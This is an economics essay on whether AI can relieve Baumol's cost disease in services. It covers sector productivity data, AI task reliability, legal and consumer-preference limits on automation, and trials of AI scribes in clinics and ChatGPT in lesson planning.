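Baumol attributed slow productivity growth in some services to the nature of the work, but Jones and Tonetti find that total factor productivity in retail trade grew 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, the same as in car manufacturing. They estimate that retail would have lost at least half of that growth if automation had stopped in 1987.

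In 2023, the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg described an "industrial revolution in services" in the US. New digital technology and better organization made some firms in retail, hospitality, personal services and medical care much more productive. These firms expanded into local markets that smaller, less efficient businesses had served. Rodrik's *Services Now Outpace Manufacturing as the Engine of Development* (2026) summarizes their work and adds official figures on labor productivity. The last column of the table compounds his growth rates over 24 years.

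| US sector | Annual growth in labor productivity, 2000–2024 | Labor productivity in 2024 relative to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 4.4% | 2.8 times |
| Food service | 3.0% | 2.0 times |
| Retail trade | 2.9% | 2.0 times |
| Accommodation | 2.1% | 1.6 times |
| Manufacturing | 0.2% | 1.05 times |

On these figures, manufacturing is the slow sector. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg suggest that official statistics miss much of the gain in services, so the gap may be even wider. Rodrik sees similar changes in poorer countries. In Brazil, for example, the delivery platform iFood gives 400,000 restaurants financial, logistical and market-analysis tools.

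This is good evidence that slow productivity growth in a service can speed up, and that a sector's future productivity can't be inferred from its past. It is weaker evidence about the services that worried Baumol most. Wholesalers and shops mainly move goods, and their customers rarely care who packed the box. The table omits schools and nursing homes. Part of the improvement also came from productive chains displacing small businesses, which can't continue once the chains have most of the market. Even wholesale trade took 16 years to double its productivity, whereas an explosively growing economy would double its output in under three years.

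### What AI can do in professional work

AI has advanced furthest in services that consist mostly of reading, writing and analysis. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did in his time. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman 2026), he distinguishes this from the harder problem of deciding what the council should do next. Reducing the staff to ten would make output per person about 3.5 times as high, a very large gain for a service that produces advice. But the gain would happen only once unless those ten people kept getting faster. The estimate is one person's judgment, and many of Furman's former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it.

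The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade its staff. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They explain that ordinary benchmarks make AI look more capable because these benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

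In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The best models' 65% score in October does not mean a firm could do without 65% of its staff. As long as someone has to find and repair the models' mistakes, the work can go no faster than that person can do so.

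Reliability matters especially in services with many steps. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of questions that people find easy, the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. A machine that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step job correctly only 54% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

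AI has so far shown little sign of a large effect on the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based mostly on evidence up to June 2026, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Its effect on total productivity growth appeared small, and the recent pickup in US productivity probably had earlier causes. Because firms need time to adopt any technology, these findings don't tell us much about what AI could do, but they do show that a capable model does not transform a service as soon as it is released.

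### Work in homes, hospitals and building sites

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy by whether the work requires someone to be physically present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a great deal of thought. At the height of the Covid pandemic, about 60% of workers could work remotely, so AI without a body might reach a large share of jobs. But school districts that taught online had significantly worse results, which suggests that teaching depends partly on the teacher's presence.

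Kording and Marinescu argue that better thinking eventually adds little unless physical work improves too. In a kitchen, even the best recipe cannot make up for having too few cooks. They expect AI to automate thinking first, because robots improve more slowly than software. Their source on robots dates from 2019, so it is weak evidence about robots in 2026. A more durable reason for this order is that a company can copy a new AI model onto thousands of computers almost at once, but has to manufacture every robot.

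A general robot would have to master work like that of the building trades. An electrician rewiring an old house has to work out where earlier owners ran the cables, open walls without wrecking them and feed wire through spaces they can't see into. Industrial robots usually avoid such problems because engineers arrange the factory around them. Robot vacuum cleaners work well in ordinary homes, but they do only one of dozens of household tasks. Hospitals have used surgical robots for years, but surgeons control most of them, so surgeons' time still limits the number of operations.

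Poor visual perception is part of the difficulty. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the test by Kelly and colleagues, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. One question was how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples closer to physical work. Shown horses pulling a plow, three recent models each answered on all three attempts that the chains hung slack, though they were taut and carrying the load. All three models also answered incorrectly that two more books would not fit on a shelf with gaps in it.

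Elorian's published examples are cases where models fail, so they can't show how often models fail overall. A robot can also move its camera or pull on a chain, which a model looking at a photograph cannot do. Still, a machine working around cables or frail patients would have to make such judgments all day, and a mistake could injure someone.

### Tasks that the law reserves for people

People would still do some work even if machines could do it perfectly, because the law requires a person. Most countries let only licensed professionals prescribe certain drugs or represent a client in court. Kording and Marinescu group courtroom advocacy with surgery, but the obstacles are different. An autonomous surgeon would need hands as skilled and dependable as a person's. AI can already compose a legal argument and speak it aloud, and it can't appear for a client mainly because courts do not allow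 it.

Better machines gradually remove technical obstacles to automation, but a legal obstacle stays until a legislature repeals it, which may happen quickly or never. The Baumol constraint increases the pressure both to repeal such laws and to keep them. As a service that the law reserves for human professionals becomes more expensive relative to everything else, its customers gain more from opening it to machines, and the profession gains more from keeping machines out.

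The more human time a legal requirement uses, the more it limits output. Suppose a doctor now spends 20 minutes on each patient, and the law comes to require only a two-minute check of an AI's decision. Each doctor could then treat at most ten times as many patients. If demand for medical care grew 30% a year, it would use up this gain in less than nine years. After that, either the check would have to become even shorter, until it was a mere formality, or the requirement would hold back the growth of medical care as a technical obstacle would.

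Rules also differ between countries. If one large economy allowed machines to do work that others reserved for people, it could grow faster than the rest, and its example might persuade them to change their rules. Legal limits could hold down world growth for long only if most large economies kept them. Many jobs face both legal and technical obstacles, though. Where only a licensed electrician may rewire a house, automating the job would require both a change in the law and a robot that could do the work.

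## Whether people accept machines in place of human services

Even if a machine can do everything a therapist or a violinist does, and the law allows it, some customers may still want a person. Whether this preference preserves the Baumol constraint depends on why they have it and what they would give up to satisfy it.

### Two reasons to prefer a person

Often people prefer a human because the human does the job better. A patient who distrusts an AI's diagnosis because AI makes too many mistakes would lose that reason once AI made fewer mistakes than doctors. In other cases, the person is part of what the customer is buying, so even a better AI could not fully replace them. The economist Alex Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, doubts that people would pay $6,500 to see an AI's album performed live, even if it were as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights*.

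A customer who weighs both considerations chooses the person when

V_person + B − P_person > V_machine − P_machine

Here V is what the results are worth to the customer, P is the price, and B is the extra value of having a person provide the service. Better machines raise V_machine until people no longer produce better results, but they cannot supply B, so only B can keep a service human-only in the long run.

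B also has to be large. If an hour with a counselor costs $60, the help is worth $80 to a client, and talking to a human being is worth another $30 to her (this is B), she comes out $50 ahead. A machine that costs $2 and gives help worth $40 would leave her $38 ahead, so she sees the counselor. Once the machine's help is also worth $80, it leaves her $78 ahead and she switches, although she likes human company as much as before. She would stay with the counselor only if B were more than $58.

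The size of B is hard to judge before a good machine exists, because customers have had no alternative to the human service. Until 1839, anyone who wanted an accurate likeness had to hire an artist. Imas recounts that many portrait painters then lost their livelihoods to photography. Painting itself flourished, as the Impressionists and their successors turned to things a camera could not do. Sitters in 1830 might have said that the painter's touch was what they valued most in a portrait, but many evidently just wanted a picture of themselves.

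### What people say about AI art and what they pay

In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. But they could say this without spending any money, and the question itself leads people toward the socially respectable answer.

Labels have a similar effect. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labeled as human-made above art labeled as AI-made, with joint work in between. The same human piece got no such premium when nobody mentioned AI, so the contrast with a machine seems to have created much of it. MIT Sloan summarizes earlier research that found the same pattern, in which people who knew the source favored human content but did not mark down AI content.

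People's behavior can differ from their stated preferences. In an experiment that the researchers themselves described in Stuff (2025), people read a short story, and some believed AI had written it. Those readers spent as much time on it as the others. Afterward, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for the same story if AI had written it, which did not match their actual choices.

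*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most careful test with real money. It set up a market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers started with a very simple game, such as a version of Pong, and improved it over three rounds of messages with an AI coding agent, playing the game between rounds. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single redesign idea and the same agent carried it out. The model could not play or revise the result.

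Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the simple one. A random price decided whether they bought it, so they gained nothing by misstating what it was worth to them. In the first study, buyers offered $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for those of amateur designers. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, drew higher offers than the amateurs' games but lower offers than the AI's. The professionals had expected their games to draw offers 17 cents higher than the AI's.

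That result concerns quality, so Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether buyers prefer human designers regardless of quality. They told some buyers who had designed each game and told others nothing. Uninformed buyers valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, and informed buyers valued them 6.0 cents more. The gap between the two groups was well within chance. Uninformed buyers could not tell the two kinds of game apart, and informed buyers nearly always remembered what they had been told. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money made no difference either.

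The experiment rules out a large human premium in this market but not a modest one. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 6 cents on the effect of disclosure, so a preference for human designers worth 6 or 7 cents on a 37-cent game would still fit the data. An AI also wrote all the code for the human games, so they were only partly human work. The designers were strangers, unlike Taylor Swift, whose audience has followed her for years. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their findings extend to superstar markets such as music and books, and expect them to apply better to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs.

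Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found similar evidence for such work in a marketplace with nearly 500 million images and videos. Buyers chose AI-generated images over human-made ones, and Goldberg and Lam expect AI to crowd out sellers who do not use it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the buyers might be bloggers who need a picture for a post or businesses that need one for a pamphlet. For these buyers a picture is an input, so B is probably close to zero.

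Fortune (2026) reports research by an economist named Zhang, who estimates that by April 2026 coding agents had increased the number of new smartphone apps by about 160% compared with two years earlier. Yet fewer apps attracted more than ten reviews. Users may have wanted human-made apps, but there are simpler explanations for the drop. Many of the new apps may have been poor, and when far more apps compete for the same number of users, the typical app gets less attention whoever made it.

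Some buyers do object to AI on principle. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement after a backlash, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*, and brands in clothing, cookware and beauty now advertise their content as human-made. Advertisers have to avoid annoying even a minority of their customers, while a seller of pictures or games can do well with just the customers who don't mind AI.

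Music probably divides in the same way. Imas writes that he loved the band Geese from the first track he heard, and that the songs meant more to him after he obsessively read about its members. B is substantial for a listener like him, but it may be tiny for someone who wants background music for cooking and never learns the performers' names.

### What exclusivity adds

Imas thinks that a preference for human work will grow as people get richer, partly because people want things that others cannot have. Imas and Madarász tested this desire in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023). In their first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight could offer money for a custom T-shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three members of the group from buying. The median offer was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

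Three further experiments supported the result. In an auction with 274 participants, bids rose when chance decided who was shut out, but much less when the people shut out were those who wanted the shirt least. The appeal therefore seems to come from other people wanting the shirt and not being able to have it, rather than from scarcity alone. In the last experiment, 100 people priced an art print when everyone could buy it and when only 60 people, picked at random, could. The median price was 50% higher when some people were excluded.

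None of these experiments involved AI. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a newer experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints described as made with different amounts of AI involvement. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas attributes the difference to a feeling that anything an AI makes can be reproduced, even when the seller promises a single copy.

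If both prints were worth $100 as one of many, the unique human print would fetch $144 and the unique AI print $121, a gap of 19%. The essay gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller. The result also comes from art, where uniqueness has long been a selling point. Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers, but most patients do not value a nurse more because other patients go without one. They may value her warmth, but that is a different motive and needs separate evidence.

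Imas's example of a service outside the arts is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut store staff, then decided that this had been a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per store and rolling back automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, says customers are staying longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats".

One company's change of course proves little. Starbucks changed its cups and seating, which are not human services, at the same time as its staffing, so the effect of the baristas can't be isolated. Extra staff can also shorten the line, and customers may care more about that than about who serves them. Managers made the decision to revive the business, without a comparison group of stores that kept the machines. At most, the case shows that a large company with strong reasons to cut labor costs thought it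 had cut them too far.

### Emotional support, medicine and care

Some people already use AI for emotional support, even though therapy looks like the service most likely to need a person, since being understood by someone is much of what the client wants. Around a quarter of people report using AI this way, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. Across three studies with 1,951 people, between 63% and 75% chose the AI.

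They expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental. For many of them, the absence of a person was an advantage, which makes B negative. But the human in question was an untrained stranger. When Shi and colleagues asked a different group about "a human" in general, which could include a friend or a therapist, more people preferred the human for personal matters.

In two of the studies, the researchers then ignored participants' choices and assigned partners at random for a five-minute text conversation. Participants who had wanted the AI and got it gave the conversation much higher ratings than those who talked to a person did. On most measures, participants who had wanted a person but got the AI rated it about as highly as others rated their human partners. Another language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had chosen it,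 so the higher ratings from those who had chosen it probably came from their expectations.

Talking to the AI also made people more likely to choose an AI for a future conversation, with 70.1% saying they would, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference held even among people who had at first wanted a human. Asking immediately after a pleasant chat might exaggerate the effect, so Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, also followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

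A survey taken today may overstate how much people will insist on a human later. But the shift toward accepting AI could reverse if people came to feel lonelier, or if AI let them down in a serious crisis. A month of short conversations can't rule out either possibility.

Price and waiting time matter at least as much as taste. Shi and colleagues point out that people who turn to AI for emotional support often have no human support available. Their alternative to a machine tonight is a therapist in several weeks, or no one at all. Even if people would choose a human therapist when both were free and immediate, that preference may have little effect on what they use.

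Medical advice depends more on results. In studies that Shi and colleagues review, outside raters judged AI's empathetic messages to be better than humans' messages, even those written by doctors or professional counselors. Several other studies found that people were less satisfied with a response once they knew it came from AI. Neither result shows whether patients would follow an AI's advice about surgery. A patient may also want a doctor because the doctor can examine her and is accountable for mistakes. A machine with good sensors could examine her too, and a company could be liable for the machine's errors.

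The two reasons are harder to separate in teaching. A tutor explains algebra, which AI can do, but may also be the reason a fourteen-year-old sits down to study. Pupils in online schooling during the pandemic still had a human teacher on the screen, so their poor results do not show that pupils need a human.

Care for the elderly includes lifting, bathing and company. People who are embarrassed to have a stranger wash them might prefer a robot, for much the same reason that some prefer to confide in an AI. This is a guess, because confiding in an AI is very different from being lifted by a machine. Human caregivers seem hardest to replace as company, which takes up only part of their day.

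Taxis are at the other end of the range. Most passengers just want to get somewhere safely, and people in several cities already pay for driverless rides. Someone who needs help with a wheelchair still has a reason to want a driver, but a better vehicle or a helper at the curb could meet that need.

### Whether computing power can make up for the human touch

Restrepo assumes that enough computing can replace any human work, including work that seems to need empathy. He defends this by asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows the client perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He then imagines an AI that uses vast amounts of computing to diagnose and treat disease, and asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from it because it lacks "the human touch".

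If a machine lacks something that people value, it can compensate by doing more or better work. This raises α, the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human work, but leaves it finite. Suppose α becomes a thousand times as large. If computing capacity kept growing at its 1980–2007 pace of 29% a year, the increase would delay replacement by about 27 years. Restrepo grants that a machine therapist that compensates in this way might be too expensive to be practical, at least at first.

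The argument is persuasive where people mainly want results. A parent may value a kind doctor, but V_machine − V_person is very large if the machine can save the child and the doctor can't. The argument is much weaker for a concert or a friend's advice, where it is hard to separate what the person does from who the person is. More computing could produce music that people enjoy more than Taylor Swift's, and some of her fans would switch to it. But others would still want to see her, and for them α would be infinite, which Restrepo's assumption rules out.

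Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, challenges the assumption on different grounds. He argues that AI learns from records, but some skills come only from living through a situation. For example, a teacher notices when a student has given up, but no record contains what she sensed. In his model, AI has no data on such experience. If a task requires it, a machine produces nothing useful however cheap computing becomes, so the task stays human permanently.

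If Wong is right, people could keep getting better results than machines forever, and even customers who did not care whether a person did the work would hire them. One of his examples is IKEA, whose chatbot was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries within two years of its 2021 launch. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote design consultants, work that Wong thinks depends on an exchange between two people. But that chatbot was far less capable than current AI, so its limits are weak evidence of what machines can never do.

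The assumption that AI has no relevant data is also too strong. A camera can record a student's posture and whether the next explanation helped, even if it can't record how the teacher felt. Machines that tutor or counsel people also collect such data as they work, as Farboodi and colleagues assume in their model of automation. Many of Shi and colleagues' participants already preferred AI trained largely on text to a human listener. But five minutes of text is a much easier test than years of teaching, so Wong could still be right about the hardest cases.

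### When a preference for people limits growth

Even customers who prefer human services may switch to machines as the relative price of human services rises. If they will pay up to twice as much for a human service as for a machine version, and the two start at the same price, they will stay with the human until the price ratio reaches two. If the ratio rises 2% a year, as in Baumol's example, that takes 35 years. If it rises 30% a year, that takes less than three years, and even customers willing to pay ten times as much will reach their limit in about nine. The preference can last longer if the premium people will pay rises with their incomes. Imas expects this of services valued for exclusivity or human attention. Trammell disputes what this implies for long-run spending, since people will also have new machine-made products to buy.

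Even customers who would never accept a machine in place of a person can buy less when the price is high. Someone who insists on live musicians may go to one concert a year instead of five and spend the money saved on other things. A parent who will not leave a baby with a machine would find it much harder to cut back on childcare. In Restrepo's terms, the childcare might be bottleneck work, while the concerts are probably supplementary.

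The elasticity of substitution (σ) between human-only services and everything else measures this difference. Suppose human-only services start at 5% of spending and their quantity stays fixed while everything else grows 30% a year. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of spending on them to spending on everything else also rises 30% a year. After 11 years, their share is about half and total growth has fallen to roughly 15%. If σ is 2, their share falls to about 1% over the same period and total growth stays just under 30%. Buyers refuse any machine version in both cases, but their refusal substantially slows growth only when they also find it hard to do without the service.

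## Automating the support work around a service that stays human

Most human services consist of a core of personal contact and the support work around it, such as records, billing, scheduling, preparation and travel. People who insist on a human doctor rarely care whether a human sends the bill. If machines take over the support work, the service gets cheaper even if the core never changes.

Suppose a medical visit costs 100, of which 60 pays for the clinician's time and 40 for support. If support costs fall by 90%, to 4, the visit costs 64, a fall of 36%. The clinician's time is now 94% of the cost. Another 90% fall in support costs would lower the cost of the visit only to 60.4, and it can't go below 60 unless the clinician's time gets cheaper too. Automating support therefore brings a large one-time saving, after which the price follows the clinician's pay.

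### Activities that combine a fast and a slow input

Baumol, Blackman and Wolff called this pattern asymptotic stagnancy in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (1985). An activity that needs both a fast-improving input and a slow-improving one gets cheaper quickly at first, but then its cost behaves more and more like the cost of the slow-improving input alone.

Television was one of their examples. Baumol's *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry* (1995) explains that transmission became so cheap that it shrank to a small part of broadcasters' budgets, leaving mostly the cost of the performers. By then, broadcasting costs were rising about as fast as those of live performance. Computing budgets changed in a similar way. Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites estimates that programming and other labor-intensive work rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to about 80% during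 the 1970s, as hardware prices collapsed.

The table applies this to the medical visit, with support costs falling 30% every year and the clinician's pay constant.

| Year | Support cost | Price of the visit | Core's share of the price | Price change during that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 60% | – |
| 1 | 28 | 88 | 68% | −12% |
| 2 | 19.6 | 79.6 | 75% | −9.5% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 90% | −4.1% |
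| 10 | 1.1 | 61.1 | 98% | −0.8% |

If the clinician's pay rises 2% a year instead, the price changes each year by roughly

(core's share × 2%) − (support's share × 30%)

At first the price falls by 10.8% a year. When the core reaches 94% of the cost, both terms are 1.9% and cancel out, so the price stops falling even though support is still getting cheaper at the same rate. Later the price rises by almost 2% a year.

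Baumol argued that the growth of health costs is a bigger problem than their level. The inflation-adjusted price of a US physician's services roughly doubled between 1948 and 1992. At that pace, rising prices would cancel out a 36% saving in 28 years.

The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, a review of a later book by Baumol, objects that efficiency can slow the growth of health spending as well as lower its level. If wasteful new treatments arrive every year and hospitals reject them every year, spending grows more slowly than it otherwise would. Similarly, if regulators and insurers keep adding paperwork, AI that handles the additions saves more every year. But those savings are relative to a future in which paperwork piles up. Even perfect automation of support work cannot make the price grow more slowly than the cost of the core human service.

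Travel is also support work, and its history shows that even a large improvement in support can do little to raise productivity in some services. A violinist from New York can now reach a concert in San Francisco in a small fraction of the time it took before the Second World War. Baumol still doubted that productivity in violin playing had even doubled in three centuries, while the number of watches one worker could make in a year had risen more than a hundredfold.

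### How much of a service is support

Clinicians in outpatient clinics spend about 27% of their time in direct contact with patients and 49.2% on electronic records and desk work, according to an earlier study cited in *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026). If records and desk work fell by 90% and clinicians used all the time saved to see more patients, each could see about 1.8 times as many. If everything except direct contact disappeared, each could see about 3.7 times as many.

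These gains are big enough to matter for total growth, but only temporarily. A 3.7-fold increase equals five years of growth at 30%, and a 1.8-fold increase equals a little over two. Suppose that human services take 90% of spending and all of them become 1.8 times as productive over ten years, or about 6% a year. If the rest of the economy grew 30% a year, total growth would be 8.4% a year during that decade and then fall back. If human services grew only 1% a year, total growth would be 3.9%.

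Not all desk work is support work, however. A doctor who reads test results and decides on a treatment is doing some of the day's most valuable work, even though no patient is in the room. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues reported in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026) that clinicians who later adopted AI spent 7.4 hours in electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and that only 2.7 of those hours went to writing documentation.

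The effect of automating support work also depends on who does it. If a billing clerk does it, automation lowers the price of a visit and frees the clerk for another job, but it gives the clinician no more time. Only automating the clinician's own support work lets the same clinician treat more patients. If clinicians are scarce, automating their support work does more to relieve the Baumol constraint than automating the clerk's.

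Teachers do much of their own support work, including planning lessons and marking. A teacher who spends half her working hours in class could teach at most twice as many lessons if all her other work were automated. But marking is partly core work, because a teacher who reads thirty essays learns what her pupils have misunderstood. Software that marked the essays for her would need to report those misunderstandings as well as the grades.

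Care work probably offers less to automate, since most of it involves contact with the client. In home care, though, travel can take up much of the working day. A caregiver who drives 15 minutes to spend 45 minutes with each client could serve a third more clients if the driving took no time. A driverless car would let her write her notes on the way, but she would still spend the 15 minutes travelling.

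### Trials of AI in clinics

The best evidence on automating support work concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note for the clinician to check. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. They compared changes among clinicians who received a scribe with changes among those who did not.

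For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes, or 10%. Total time in electronic records fell by only 13.4 minutes, so clinicians probably spent some of the saved time on other record work. Clinicians with scribes saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

The gain in patients was small mainly because the 10% saving was small relative to clinicians' total work, and they don't appear to have wasted most of it. For every eight hours of appointments, clinicians spent about 3.5 hours on records outside scheduled hours, which makes at least 11.5 hours of work. A net saving of 13.4 minutes is 1.9% of that, close to the 1.7% rise in visits. Even if AI wrote every note instantly and clinicians used all the time saved for appointments, they could see only about 30% more patients, the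 equivalent of one year of explosive growth.

Clinicians at four of the five centers chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the result. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot had no significant effect. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

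Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per visit for DAX. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this with a study of 99 clinicians matched to similar colleagues, in which documentation time fell by 0.8 minutes per patient, from 5.3 to 4.5. Record work after hours increased in the same study, so some of the work may have moved to the evening.

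Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, found larger effects in a health network that gave 1,868 physicians access to a scribe at different times. Physicians with access handled five or six more appointments a month, compared with about two more in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues. They also billed about 35 more work relative value units a month. US health systems use these units to measure physicians' output and often to set their pay. Aslim and colleagues describe the increase as about 20%, but it is 15% of their own starting average of 226.8 units.

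Six extra visits would account for less than half of that rise, even if each were worth 2.80 units, the value Aslim and colleagues give for a long, complex visit. The rest must come from higher billing per visit or from other services. The researchers argue that better notes let physicians bill for complex care they had previously underreported. Such billing would be legitimate, but it would raise income without adding care. Abridge, which makes the scribe, supplied data for the study.

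A study at UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, shows a similar gap. UCSF reports that clinicians with AI scribes saw 2.8% more patients, and that insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Billing units rose about 5.8%, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, and the researchers could not tell whether the difference reflected more care or fuller coding. If it was mostly coding, insurers paid more for the same visits, whereas automating support is supposed to make each visit cost less.

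The saving may not cover the cost of the software yet. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brings in $167 a month in extra revenue per clinician, at the rates paid by Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Subscriptions cost from $99 to more than $600 a month, according to *Berta* (2026), which presents a free alternative. But software prices can fall quickly, so this is a weak argument against scribes in the long run.

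Clinicians may have gained in other ways. In the randomized trial, those with either scribe reported less stress and exhaustion, and a second randomized trial, summarized by Consultant360, also found less exhaustion. If this keeps doctors from quitting, it could eventually add more capacity than the minutes saved, but two-month trials are too short to test that.

None of this shows yet in national figures. In Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), the economist Andy Cates notes that jobs in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the US, the UK and Japan since the end of 2023. He thinks AI has made clinics' administrative work more productive, but that this may only offset how much the hiring in health care lowers national productivity. Official statistics can also miss improvements in care, because health output is hard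 to measure.

### A trial of AI in lesson planning

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?* describes the main school trial, which involved 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. Researchers randomly assigned schools either to use ChatGPT with a guide or to avoid generative AI. The trial began with an older model, the free version of ChatGPT available in summer 2024.

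The research foundation NFER evaluated a trial in which teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons for the first two years of secondary school, while teachers without it spent 81.5 minutes. Those with ChatGPT spent 31% less time, and NFER found no evidence of a difference in the quality of the materials. Teachers mostly used ChatGPT for one or two parts of a lesson, such as writing quiz questions, so current models could probably save much more time.

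But 25 minutes is less than 1% of a 50-hour week, and saving it did not lead to more pupils per teacher. According to NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, teachers typically spent the time on other planning or teaching tasks, or worked less. Both are benefits, but a school that employs the same teachers for the same classes has the same costs as before, plus the price of any software. To turn saved planning time into cheaper schooling, the school would have to give each teacher more or larger classes.

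### Where saved time can go

Making support work cheaper can increase demand for it. When a note takes seconds to write, doctors may write longer ones, and insurers may ask for details that nobody would have typed by hand. If clinics use AI to claim more, insurers have a reason to use AI to challenge the claims, which creates more work for the software on both sides. This extra work costs little as long as machines do it, but it becomes a bottleneck again if a clinician has to read and approve every exchange.

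The saved time can also go into higher standards of care. Rotenstein, quoted in *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* (Becker's Physician Leadership), thinks clinicians probably spent the minutes they saved on messages, chart review and other tasks for patients. A commentary quoted in *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* (The Medical Republic) warns against using saved time for more visits instead of better care. Patients might agree, since a doctor with more time may catch something a hurried one would miss. But if all the time goes into longer visits, the number of visits stays the same and their price does not fall.

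Staffing rules can block the saving altogether. If a hospital must have one nurse for every five patients, it still needs just as many nurses after software halves their paperwork. The patients get more attention, but the cost stays the same. Limits on class sizes and on the number of infants per childcare worker have the same effect. Regulators could relax such rules once each worker has more time, but only where paperwork was the reason for the limit. Childcare would still need a limit on infants per worker because one adult can carry only a few babies out of a fire.

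### Whether the core can shrink

The strict limit of 60 on the price of the medical visit assumes that the clinician's part cannot be divided. Baumol gave two reasons why human services are hard to automate: each case needs individual attention, and people judge quality by how much time the provider spends on them. AI weakens the first reason, since a language model can tailor its questions to each patient. The second reason is partly a belief about quality, and that belief can change.

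The history of computing suggests that the part of a service that needs human labor today may not always need it. In the analysis by Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, programming was the slow, labor-intensive part of computing, and coding agents now do much of it.

A medical visit could be divided similarly. An AI could take the patient's history beforehand and explain the treatment afterward, leaving the examination and the hardest decisions to the doctor. If machines took over half of the core at a tenth of the cost, the cost of the visit would fall from 64 to 37, with 30 for the doctor, 3 for the machines' part of the core and 4 for support. Patients may also need fewer visits. Baumol noted that when medical innovation shortens treatment, spending per illness rises more slowly than the cost of a day in the hospital.

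How long the price can keep falling depends on whether machine work can replace human time. The example assumes that every visit needs a fixed amount of both (σ = 0). Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, study public services in the EU with a more flexible formula:

unit cost = (machine cost)^I × (wage)^(1−I)

Here I is the share of tasks that machines do, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. With I at 0.4, a 90% fall in machine costs cuts the price of the service by 60%, and the next 90% fall cuts it by another 60%. The price can keep falling because each unit of the service uses more machine work and less human time. This is plausible for diagnosis, where better preparation could shorten the consultation, but not for an hour of company, which takes an hour of a person's time.

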